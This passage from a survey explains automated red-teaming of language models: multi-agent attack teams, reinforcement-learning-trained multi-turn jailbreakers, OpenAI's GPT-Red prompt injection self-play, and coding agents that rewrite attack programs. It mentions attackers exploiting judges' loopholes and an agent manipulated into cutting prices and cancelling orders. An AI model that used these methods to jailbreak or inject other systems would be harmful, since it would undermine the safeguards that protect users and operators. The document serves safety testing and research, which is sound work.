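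L2C represents the team as a graph. Each node is a role with its instructions, the links set the order of work, and a separate list specifies which outputs each role receives. In one pass, the roles work in order and produce a message for the target. The controller then receives the target's reply, the verdict, a record of what every role received and wrote, and the remaining budget. It can continue with the same team, refine a role's instructions, restructure the team, or lock it, in which case the team keeps attacking without the controller.

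Suppose a reviewer model notes that the chatbot is less strict with IT staff, but the writer model never gets the note. The chatbot's refusal alone wouldn't reveal the problem, but the record shows that the note is missing from the writer's input. The controller can then add a link that delivers it in the next pass.

To create training examples, Xing and colleagues paused cases after the first pass and compared up to four options: continuing, locking, one change of instructions and one change of structure. They ran each option five times from the same point. An option counted as better than continuing if it

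- succeeded more often and used less than 5% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or
- succeeded at least as often and used over 5% fewer tokens.

If continuing succeeds in two of five runs at an average of 3.0 million tokens, a restructured team that succeeds in three at 3.1 million would qualify, but one at 3.2 million would not. Five runs give only a rough estimate of success, so the researchers kept a label only if it stayed the same when they left out any one run. This produced 296 examples, and they added 300 demonstrations of valid changes.

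They then compared the controller with more restricted versions on 159 HarmBench goals, with three runs per goal. The roles ran on Mixtral 8x7B, the target was Llama 3.1 70B, and each run could use up to 8 million tokens.

| Version | Successful runs | Average tokens | Calls to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 84.5% | 3.35 million | 7.6 |
| No locking | 84.3% | 4.25 million | 7.8 |
| Instructions can change, structure can't | 80.2% | 3.90 million | 9.8 |
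| Nothing changes after the start | 77.8% | 4.15 million | 11.4 |
| Untrained controller | 75.0% | 4.85 million | 13.2 |

The full controller beat the fixed team by 6.7 percentage points, or about 32 of 477 runs, and used fewer tokens. The fixed team was a fairly strong baseline because it started with a graph designed for the goal. Locking saved about a fifth of the tokens and barely reduced success, which suggests that many later changes weren't worth making. Reorganising a team badly seems worse than leaving it alone, since the untrained controller had the lowest success rate and used the most tokens. Xing and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

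The savings also leave out L2C's development, which used 12.4 billion tokens. AutoRedTeamer used 6.8 billion in development and 0.5 million more than L2C per run, so L2C would need about 11,200 runs to make up the difference. A company that tests every new model may run it that many times, but someone with a few hundred goals won't.

### Coordination or extra calls

A fair test of a team against a single attacker, like a fair test of adaptation, gives both sides the same base model, the same judge and the same number of calls to the target. It must also give the single attacker as many tokens as the whole team uses, including those for planning, reviewing and passing messages, and let it start again until its budget runs out. None of the tests of teams and coordinators described here meets all these conditions.

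| Test | Single attacker | Calls to target | Total tokens | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | PAIR, Crescendo | Not matched | Not matched | Not clearly the same |
| Zhang and colleagues | Crescendo | Same limit | Not matched | Same |
| Xing and colleagues | PAIR | Counted, not matched | Same limit, different use | Same |
| Dou and Yang | Crescendo in PyRIT | Same turn limit | Not matched | Same scoring instructions |
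| Shen and colleagues | None | – | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues' test comes closest to matching the number of calls each method makes to the target. With budgets and judges fixed, Crescendo beat X-Teaming on three of four targets. X-Teaming's team of models therefore had no general advantage, even though it could use unlimited tokens for planning. Its rules for rewriting and retrying helped when the researchers combined them with Crescendo's way of writing messages, so parts of a team's design can be useful without its planner.

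Xing and colleagues come closest to giving the methods equal numbers of tokens. With Mixtral and Llama, PAIR succeeded in 68.5% of runs and L2C in 84.5%, both with a limit of 8 million tokens. But PAIR used only 2.45 million on average, and L2C used 3.35 million. PAIR failed in 31.5% of runs, and at most 10% of its runs used more than 5.4 million tokens, so at least two thirds of its failures left 2.6 million or more unused. This is probably because PAIR has its own limit on rounds. It would have been a much stronger baseline if it had been restarted with the remaining tokens.

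Dividing average tokens by the success rate gives about 3.6 million tokens per success for PAIR and 4.0 million for L2C. Against GPT-5.4, a harder target, both need about 4.8 million. This measure favours an attacker that gives up early on hard goals, but it shows that L2C used more tokens to achieve its higher success rate.

L2C has a clearer advantage in calls to the target, making 7.6 per run compared with PAIR's 18.4. But it used about 440,000 tokens per call, more than three times as many as PAIR. Using more tokens to make fewer calls is worthwhile if the target is slow, expensive or likely to block a suspicious user, but not if the target is cheap and the tester pays mainly for the attacking models.

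### Errors that pass from role to role

Dividing the work also creates more places where information can be lost. AMT-X's analyser reads only the first 1,500 characters of a reply. If the chatbot opens with a long refusal and then hints at the PIN, the analyser may report a firm refusal, and the code will choose a more cautious technique. The attacker still has the full conversation, but the instructions it receives reflect the analyser's mistake.

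X-Teaming depends heavily on its verifier, because the planner and optimiser are also given the verifier's scoring rules and work towards high scores. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, X-Teaming's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 87.9% to 72.6%.

L2C's records are one remedy. When Xing and colleagues hid them from the controller, leaving it only the target's reply and the verdict, the success rate fell from 84.5% to 81.5% and the team of models used 31% more tokens. The controller could apparently still find changes that worked, but less efficiently.

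Records don't help with mistakes that all the roles share. If Qwen never produces a certain approach when it writes messages, it may not produce it as an optimiser either. GPT-4o was X-Teaming's planner and verifier and also one of its targets, so a reply that GPT-4o wrongly scores as a success could pass every check. Rahman and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed with those of HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time and with those of Llama Guard 3 69.1% of the time. That leaves many doubtful cases, though the other judges make mistakes too.

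AMT-X's mixed jury is meant to reduce this risk, but Shen and colleagues did not measure whether it does. One juror, Gemma 3 12B, was also a target, and the attacker came from the same company as two of the targets. The attacking side ran on a single model. A direct test would run the team once with one base model and once with several, keeping the roles, tokens and target calls fixed, and count the goals that only the mixed team reached. The models would need to be about equally strong, since otherwise the mixed team might do better just because it includes a stronger model.

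## Training an attacker over many rounds

Most of the attackers described so far store what they learn as text, in a conversation, a set of notes or a library, without changing the models that write the attacks. Researchers can also train the attacker, updating its weights after each batch of attempts so that it writes better attacks from the first message on. When Perez and colleagues did this in 2022, most of their attacker's questions ended up containing the same word. Later researchers have worked mainly on identifying which messages in a long attack contributed to its success and on keeping the attacker from settling on a single approach.

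### States, actions, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. *MJ* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-turn jailbreak in these terms. For the PIN chatbot, the parts are as follows.

- The state sₜ is what the attacker can see before turn t, namely the goal and the conversation so far.
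- The action aₜ is the attacker's next message.
- The reward rₜ is the judge's score for the chatbot's reply. The attacker gets −1 if it refuses to write a message at all.
- The policy is the attacker itself, which gives every possible message a probability that depends on the state.

The return from turn t is the sum of the rewards still to come:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−t) r_T

Here T is the number of turns, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, where lower values make later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the average return from the first turn, R₁. Park and colleagues set γ to 1, so a success on the fifth turn counts as much as one on the first.

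Their method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as do the next three attackers described here. In GRPO, the attacker makes a group of attempts at the same goal, and the program compares each attempt's score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts get the PIN and score 1, and the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The program makes the words in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. It limits the size of each update and penalises the attacker for differing too much from the original model. If all eight attempts fail with the same score, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing, which makes it hard to start training against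 a very resistant target.

### Crediting the right message

Suppose the judge scores only the last reply, and the attacker makes these two attempts.

| Turn | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about holiday dates | Asks who handles security |
| 2 | Asks who handles security | Poses as IT staff |
| 3 | Poses as IT staff | Insults the chatbot |
| 4 | Asks for the PIN and gets it | Asks for the PIN and is refused |
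| Reward | 1 | 0 |

Basic GRPO gives all four messages in attempt 1 an advantage of +1 and all four in attempt 2 an advantage of −1. This rewards the question about holidays, which didn't help, and penalizes two useful messages in attempt 2 as much as the insult. Over many attempts these errors partly cancel out, because useful messages appear more often in successes, but the attacker needs more attempts to learn the same thing.

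Park and colleagues have the judge score every reply. Giving each message the sum of these scores would still be misleading, as in this second example.

| Turn | Score in attempt X | Score in attempt Y | Return from this turn, X | Return from this turn, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

X has the higher total, so all its messages would get more credit than Y's, even though its last two achieved nothing. MJ instead compares the attempts turn by turn and ignores rewards that came before the message being scored. X's first two messages then get positive credit and its last two get negative credit.

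MJ calculates the credit for a turn as w₁I + w₂F. I is the number of standard deviations by which the turn's own reward exceeds the group's average for that turn. F is the same measure for the return from the next turn on. One version of MJ uses fixed weights w₁ and w₂. The other adjusts them to the spread of scores in the group, which gives the same result as comparing the returns in the table.

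This method doesn't fix the problem in the first example. If only the last reply has a score and γ is 1, the return is the same from every turn, and the holiday question still gets full credit. MJ needs a judge that can recognise partial progress, and it removes only a turn's credit for what happened before it.

Park and colleagues trained a small attacker, Qwen3-4B, against Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on four small open models. With up to three attempts of five turns each, the two versions of the attacker achieved 98.3% and 97.9% of goals on average, compared with 86.6% and 86.2% for the best earlier trained attackers, SEMA and TROJail. This measure counts a success at any turn, which suits an attacker rewarded at every turn. When only the last reply of a single attempt counted, SEMA and Park's MJ were about equal on the model they had trained against (71.1% and 71.4%), but MJ led by 57.2%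 to 43.9% on the other models.

Those others included GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model on which MJ achieved at most 3.6% of any benchmark's goals. When the researchers trained MJ directly against GPT-OSS-20B, it achieved 88% to 96% of goals by the more generous measure. The difference in measures probably doesn't explain so large a change. A model that resists an attacker trained against a different model may do much worse against one trained against it directly.

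TRACE, the system in *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much each earlier message contributed to a successful attempt. It deletes one message and its reply, sends the same last message again, and credits the deleted message with the drop in the judge's score. Suppose attempt 1 scored 1.0. Deleting the holiday question leaves the score at 1.0, so its credit is 0. Deleting the question about security lowers the score to 0.7, for a credit of 0.3, and deleting the claim to be IT staff lowers it to 0.1, for a credit of 0.9.

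TRACE converts these credits into multipliers for the attempt's overall advantage:

mₜ = (1 − λ) + λ(T − 1) × exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

Here zₜ is the credit for turn t, measured in standard deviations from the attempt's average, and the sum runs over all turns but the last. The setting λ controls how unequal the multipliers can be. With λ = 1, the multipliers for the first three messages in the example are about 0.2, 0.5 and 2.3. The last message always has a multiplier of 1. The four multipliers average 1, so the attempt as a whole counts as much as before.

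When an attempt fails, TRACE more heavily penalises messages that strayed from the goal or were unlike those in successful attempts at the same stage, such as openly harmful requests made too early. It also penalises the attacker for every refusal.

He and colleagues found that 52.9% of the earlier turns in successful attempts were redundant, meaning the attack still worked without them. That figure depends on how redundancy is tested. If the last message works 80% of the time regardless of what came before, and each deletion is tested with only one new reply, a fifth of the useless turns will look essential. And if the attacker claims to be IT staff twice, deleting either claim leaves the other in place, so both look redundant.

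The paper tests its training method by adding one part at a time to the same attacker, Qwen2.5-3B, which makes the test fairer than most comparisons between papers. The table gives the share of goals achieved in one attempt, averaged over three benchmarks and three targets.

| Training | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0% |
| GRPO with one score per attempt | 72.4% |
| Plus credit by turn in successful attempts | 77.5% |
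| Plus blame by turn in failed attempts | 81.6% |
| Plus a penalty for refusals | 85.0% |

Basic GRPO added 43 percentage points, and assigning credit more precisely added another 13. The same classifier gave the rewards and judged these results, so some of the gain could come from the attacker learning to exploit the classifier's mistakes. However, TRACE also beat earlier attacks according to two other judges.

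### Planning every message in advance, or reading the replies

TRACE and MJ read each reply before they write the next message. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that writes all its messages at once, before the target replies. This makes the search much simpler because the attacker explores only possible messages, not every combination of messages and replies. It also prevents the target's harmless answers from drawing the attacker off topic.

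SEMA's developers first fine-tuned the attacker on its own plans so that it would stop refusing the task and would use the right format. They then sent each plan to a target and scored the last reply:

reward = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and alignment measures whether the reply still answers the original request. A reply with risk 0.8, detail 0.8 and alignment 0.1 scores only 0.08. When Feng and colleagues removed alignment from the reward, the average share of goals achieved fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. When they rewarded the attacker for any reply that wasn't a refusal, it learned to ask harmless questions that the target never refused, and it achieved none of its goals.

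In its main test, SEMA achieved 80.1% of the goals in AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, with one attempt at each goal on three targets. The best earlier attack achieved 46.2%. SEMA had trained on 80% of the AdvBench goals, which made this part of the test easier, but it also achieved 75.0% on HarmBench, which it had not trained on.

A fixed plan can't respond to a refusal, and it continues even if the target has already complied. *SEMA-AUTO* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains an attacker that reads each reply and decides whether to continue. The attacker needs a judge during training but not during attacks.

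The researchers' first versions all failed in the same way, which they call decision collapse. Within one or two updates, the attacker either always stopped after one message or always continued to the limit, and it never recovered. Reinforcement learning can reward only the decisions an attacker makes, so once the attacker never chooses to stop, a reward for stopping at the right time has no effect. The reward for a successful attack can also outweigh the signal about whether stopping was right.

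They solved this by teaching the decision separately. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the attacker on conversations labelled with the correct decision at each turn. During reinforcement learning, they also compared each decision with the correct one and corrected the attacker directly, whether or not it had sampled the correct option. On a test where always giving the same answer scores 0.5, the attacker's accuracy was 0.60 without this extra training signal and 0.92 with the strongest version.

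Feng and colleagues trained SEMA, SEMA-Auto and TRACE against Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on that model and four others. The table gives the average share of HarmBench goals achieved in one attempt. The first column counts only success in the final reply, and the second counts success on any turn. The attacker could use up to ten turns.

| Attacker | Reads replies? | Final reply | Any reply |
|---|---|---|---|
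| SEMA | No | 67.4% | 83.8% |
| TRACE | Yes | 67.9% | 72.1% |
| SEMA-Auto | Yes | 82.2% | 88.8% |

SEMA-Auto leads SEMA by 15 points when only the final reply is scored, but by 5 when earlier replies also count, so much of its advantage comes from stopping at the right time. SEMA often gets the forbidden answer and then continues until the target refuses or the topic changes. TRACE also reads the target's replies, yet it did no better than SEMA when only the final reply was scored and worse when earlier replies counted, so reading the replies can't be enough on its own to beat SEMA.

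Reading the target's replies seems to help more when the target is unfamiliar. SEMA-Auto led SEMA by 4 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 23 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model that neither attacker had trained against. But the two attackers also differ in how they were trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading replies.

Newer models resisted all the attackers except new versions that the researchers trained directly against those models. The next table gives the results of that training, again as the share of HarmBench goals achieved in one attempt, judged by the final reply.

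| Target | SEMA | TRACE | SEMA-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 61.6% | 54.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.1% | 27.7% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 39.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26.4% | 3.8% | 38.4% |

No untrained attack achieved more than 6.3% of these goals on GPT-6 Astra, so testing with these attacks alone would make the model look much safer than it is. But TRACE's failure on Astra shows that direct training isn't always enough. TRACE may have succeeded too rarely at first to have much to learn from, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

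Training doesn't necessarily produce an attacker that is good at conversation. Slingshot, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, tries to get an agent to misuse its tools. Its attacks became short commands instead of long attempts at persuasion. On difficult tasks kept out of its training, it succeeded 67.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. If these are success rates per attempt and all the tasks were equally hard, the baseline would need about 65 independent attempts per task to match Slingshot's rate.

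MJ and SEMA-Auto also learned to finish quickly. MJ's successful attempts took 1.7 turns on average to get a first forbidden reply, and SEMA's took 3.1. But attack length depends partly on what the training rewards. When Feng and colleagues lowered the score SEMA-Auto needed for success from 0.95 to 0.7, its attacks shortened from about 2.5 turns to 1.

### Training attacker and target together

In the methods described so far, the attacker improved while the target stayed the same. In *MART* (2023), Ge, Zhou and colleagues trained both in alternating rounds. The attacker wrote prompts and trained on those that worked, the target trained on its own safe answers, and the next round began with the improved versions of both.

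Variety remained a problem. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated attackers tended either to repeat known approaches or to come up with new ones that didn't work. That year, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to generate many different goals, then trained an attacker to achieve them, with an extra reward for attacks that differed from its earlier ones.

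GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, uses self-play on a much larger scale. It started from GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models. OpenAI built most of the training environments from ordinary tasks it already used to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email, writing code and using a computer through screenshots.

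1. The program picks a task, a defender (the target in self-play) and a goal, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data. It also picks the one place where the attacker may add text, for example the body of an email.
2. The attacker sees limited information about the task, usually including the user's latest message. It tests drafts on the defender and then submits a final attack.
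3. Programs and language models check whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and also finishes the user's task.
6. Both models train on the results.

The defender's reward depends on finishing the task because the defender could otherwise learn to resist attacks by refusing to do anything. The validity checks keep the attacker from winning with attacks that no outsider could carry out. For example, someone who controls a web page can change its text but not the way the search tool works, so an attack that breaks the tool's format doesn't count.

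Jailbreaks need different checks. The judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, so an attacker could get a high score by supplying harmful text and asking the model to translate it. OpenAI rejects such attacks because the reply gives the user nothing new. It also rejects conversations that a user wouldn't plausibly write.

Attackers could still exploit some loopholes when they targeted a chatbot's standing instructions. One chatbot was told never to use certain symbols. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the judging program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI acknowledges that its attackers often exploit ambiguous rules like this. Such a success reveals a flaw in the rule or the judging program, but not necessarily in the chatbot.

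### Why one defender is not enough

In early experiments with only one defender, OpenAI's attackers often suffered mode collapse, narrowing to a few kinds of attack. This follows from the reward. If approach A works 60% of the time on the only defender and approach B never works, the attacker gets the most reward by always using A and has no reason to examine the defender first.

Suppose training adds a second defender on which B works 60% of the time and A never does. Always using A now succeeds only 30% of the time on average, but an attacker that first finds out which defender it faces can still succeed 60% of the time. Training with several defenders therefore rewards the attacker for looking for each one's weakness.

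OpenAI tested this by training an attacker against nine defenders whose weights stayed fixed. OpenAI then took the attacks that had worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. They often failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender rather than finding one attack that worked on all nine.

In a smaller experiment, training the defenders at the same time also helped the attacker succeed against more than one defender. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose, then fell as the defender learned to resist its latest approach. Later versions of the attacker almost always did better than earlier ones, even against old defenders. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and were more prone to mode collapse.

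OpenAI also found that self-play improved a defender's resistance faster and further than training against a fixed attacker, whether or not that attacker had access to the defender's replies. OpenAI reports this result only for direct prompt injections.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

In OpenAI's best-known result, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's own copy of a public indirect prompt injection competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, and the human testers succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red had trained on different scenarios and goals.

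GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.1 and revise them, and OpenAI doesn't report giving the people as many tests, so the comparison doesn't measure skill alone. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better once it could test its drafts, as OpenAI's experiment with sequential queries would suggest. Much of the gap between 84% and 13% may therefore come from access to the target.

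The effect of training is clearer when GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 can both query the target. GPT-Red succeeded more often with the same number of calls, and it also tended to make more calls. OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not generate.

GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. In the price attack, Vendy accepted a false claim that the message came from a trusted administrator.

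This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a system in use. But the result comes from one agent, which the simulation closely matched. An outsider would usually have to build such a simulation, or practise on the real system and risk being noticed.

In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to get a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data in ten scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. Both could choose which scenario to attack next and use lessons from earlier ones, so GPT-Red had a written memory as well as its trained weights. OpenAI ran each attacker three times. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept succeeding on harder ones. Training seems to have helped most on the harder scenarios, although ten scenarios are too few to estimate how large the difference would be elsewhere.

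### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, on attacks from GPT-Red. It had trained previous models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the improvement between models can't all be due to GPT-Red itself. The results for GPT-5.6 come from different tests and can't be combined into one score.

| Test | What the figure measures | Result for GPT-5.6 |
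|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | Share that succeeded | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the target's reasoning | Share resisted | 95.9% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red in the copied competition | Average success rate per attempt | Below 4% |
| Indirect injections by people in the original competition | Share resisted | 100% |
| Indirect injections kept out of training | Share resisted in each test set | Over 50% to 89% |

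The 0.05% figure, or one in 2,000, is the most impressive, but it covers only direct injections by an attacker whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. The attacks in the second row contain text that looks like the target's own reasoning, which the target may follow as if it had written the text itself. GPT-5.1 had resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, so the improvement is very large.

The third row gives a success rate per attempt. At an average of 4%, an attacker with 20 independent attempts per scenario could succeed at least once in up to 56% of scenarios (1 − 0.96^20). The share would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. OpenAI also ran this test without the additional safeguards around its deployed models, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

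For the 100% in the fourth row, OpenAI checked the one apparent success by hand and found that the judge was wrong. The attacks were written for earlier models, so they don't show how well GPT-5.6 would resist people who could study it and adapt their attacks.

The last row gives the best test of whether GPT-5.6 learned something general. OpenAI kept some datasets and all of agentic coding out of its training. It also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. GPT-5.6 improved on all these tests, but in the worst case nearly half the attacks still counted as successes. Some of those may be scoring errors, which OpenAI says can keep any model from reaching 100%.

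OpenAI reports that the training left GPT-5.6's other abilities unaffected and did not make it refuse legitimate requests. But all the results for GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI's own tests, and outsiders can't repeat the attacks while the company keeps GPT-Red internal. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks, images and content-policy jailbreaks. GPT-Red's results are therefore weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 would withstand an attacker like SEMA-Auto, which specialises in multi-turn jailbreaks.

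## Letting an agent redesign the attack method

PAIR can rewrite its prompts and GPT-Red can learn new behaviors in training, but both run inside programs that people wrote. Researchers decided when PAIR starts a new chain and what information GPT-Red gets before it attacks. Several systems from 2026 let a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, change the program itself.

An ordinary attacker searches for a message that gets the PIN from the PIN chatbot, while a coding agent searches for a program that writes such messages. The agent might have the program sort the chatbot's refusals by type, or use one method for requests about the PIN and another for requests about salaries. A tester can then run the finished program on a new goal or chatbot without repeating the search.

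### The cycle in AutoRISE

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft in which a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, can rewrite any part of the attack method. The whole method is in one file, which starts with nine known techniques. A separate testing program, which the agent may not modify, scores the results.

1. The agent reads the results of the last cycle, including which techniques worked on which targets and why the judges decided as they did. It also reads its own notes from earlier cycles.
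2. It forms a hypothesis about what went wrong and edits the file.
3. The testing program runs the new version for five minutes. Three judges from different companies rate each reply, and an attempt succeeds if at least two of them agree.
4. The agent keeps the edit if the score has risen and otherwise restores the earlier version.
5. It records what it tried and what happened, so even a rejected edit leaves something to learn from.

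The score combines five measures, each from 0 to 1:

S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + categories + targets)

Success is the share of attempts that succeeded. Diversity measures how much the attacks in one cycle differ in meaning, and novelty is the share of those attacks that differ from attacks in the previous three cycles. The last two measures are the share of harm categories with at least three successes and the share of targets with at least one success.

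Suppose version 1 succeeds in 50% of attempts and scores 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1 on the other measures, for a total of 0.64. Version 2 succeeds in 60% of attempts but repeats itself, scoring 0.4, 0.3, 0.75 and 1, for a total of 0.605. The agent goes back to version 1 because its total is higher, even though version 2 succeeded more often.

The published algorithm compares each version with the one from the previous cycle, not with the best so far. If three versions score 0.60, 0.50 and 0.55, the agent rejects the second but keeps the third, even though the first scored higher.

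### What the freedom to rewrite code added

To test whether rewriting code helps, Gautam and colleagues ran the agent under three sets of rules, for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. The strictest set let it change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. The second also let it write new techniques in plain language and add them to the file, much as a strategy library grows. The third let it change any of the code.

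| What the agent could change | Successful attempts, average of cycles 18–30 | Best cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 46% | 55% |
| Numbers and a library of techniques | 64% | 83% |
| All the code | 79% | 85% |

Giving the agent full freedom produced the best average, but the best library cycle came within two points of it. The main difference seems to be that the unrestricted agent stayed near its peak. Each new technique in the library raised the novelty score for only a cycle or two before the attacks began to resemble each other again. Code can assemble attacks from interchangeable parts, which makes it easier to keep them varied. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a scoring rule that requires novelty, and a tester who wanted only a high success rate might see a smaller gap. The experiment used one target and apparently one run per set of rules, so it doesn't measure how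 much the results would vary.

### How AutoRISE did on other models

For their main test, Gautam and colleagues ran the unrestricted agent twice. The Standard run targeted GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3, and the Frontier run targeted the more resistant GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. They kept 200 successful prompts from each run, favouring those the judges had rated most severe, and tried both sets on 11 models from five families. Neither run had attacked five of these models, and the table gives the share of prompts that succeeded on those five. JBDistill-Bench, a selection of prompts from existing attacks, was on average the strongest of the eight comparison sets.

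| Target | Standard | Frontier | JBDistill-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.5% | 41.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 40.5% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 44.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Average | 40.0% | 35.7% | 23.0% |

The Standard set's average lead of 17.0 points comes mostly from two small models. GPT-4.1-mini accounts for 60% of it and is closely related to GPT-4.1, which the agent had practised on. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the average lead falls to 8.5 points. The Frontier set has a lower average but did about equally well on four of the five models, so it is better evidence that an attack program can work beyond the models it was developed on.

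Gautam and colleagues also report gains of up to 16 points on frontier models, but those gains are on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the models the agent had spent 150 cycles attacking. On GPT-5.2, the only comparable model the agent had not attacked, the Frontier set led the best existing set by 7.1 points.

None of these figures compares AutoRISE with another adaptive attacker at an equal budget. The existing sets are fixed prompts that the researchers sent unchanged, and some, such as AdvBench, are mostly plain harmful requests. The two AutoRISE runs took about 15 hours and cost $116 in model calls, which is cheap compared with training an attacker. Each success cost about 7 cents in the Standard run and 29 cents in the Frontier run, though many of those successes may be versions of the same few attacks.

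### AgenticRed: breeding whole systems

AutoRISE repeatedly edits one program. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) instead has GPT-5 write complete new attacking systems, each with its own roles, memory and search procedure. GPT-5 starts from an archive of two human-written systems and can read their code and success rates.

In each generation, GPT-5 writes three new systems. Each attempts 16 attack goals, and the best then attempts 50 and enters the archive, where GPT-5 can build on it. The process also passes on lists of successful and failed prompts. When GPT-5 wrote only one system per generation, the best result after ten generations was 6 percentage points lower, so choosing among several candidates helped a little.

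The best systems achieved 96% of HarmBench goals on Llama-2-7B (2023), 98% on Llama-3-8B (2024) and 100% on Qwen3-8B (2025), all small open models. Yuan and colleagues then ran the system developed on Llama-2-7B unchanged on larger and newer models. The table compares this system with X-Teaming, whose figures come from another team's tests.

| Target | Goals reached | Queries per success | Goals reached by X-Teaming |
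|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 94 | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 221 | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 46 | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 96% | 167 | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 957 | 67.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 736 | 47.5% |

It is impressive that a program developed against a 2023 model works on GPT-5.2 at all. But the human-designed X-Teaming is close behind on most targets and ahead on one, and the budgets and judges may differ. A system developed on Qwen3-8B needed only 85 queries per success on GPT-5.2 but reached half as many goals (44%), so the more successful system may lead partly because it tries more often.

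All these targets are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Untrained attacks rarely succeeded against that model in Feng and colleagues' tests, but those tests did not include AgenticRed.

### Claudini: improving attacks that use a model's internals

*Claudini*, by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), applies the same cycle to white-box attacks. These attacks don't persuade the target of anything. They look for a short string of tokens, usually meaningless to a reader, that makes the target produce a chosen text when someone adds it to the input. The measure of progress is the loss

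L = −Σ log p(tᵢ)

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the target gives to the i-th token of the chosen text, given the tokens before it. The loss is zero if the target is certain to produce the text, and it grows as the text becomes less likely. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the target's gradients to decide which tokens to replace.

The coding agent rewrites the algorithm that searches for these strings, rather than writing the strings itself. It starts with code and results for 33 published methods, and every new version of the algorithm gets the same amount of computing power.

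One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that checks messages for harmful content. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best published method got the model to pass 47.5% of those requests. The agent's best algorithms from two separate runs reached 75% and 80%.

In the other experiment, the agent practised on three small open models, making each produce random strings of tokens. Its algorithms then worked on a different task, forcing a different model to print one harmless word. Meta researchers and others had trained that model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, to resist prompt injection. The best of these algorithms succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best published method, with automatically tuned settings, succeeded in 82%.

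On new random strings, the agent's best version had a far lower loss than the best tuned method on Qwen-2.5-7B (0.27 versus 2.24). On Llama-2-7B its loss was higher (4.49 versus 3.16), although the agent had practiced on that model.

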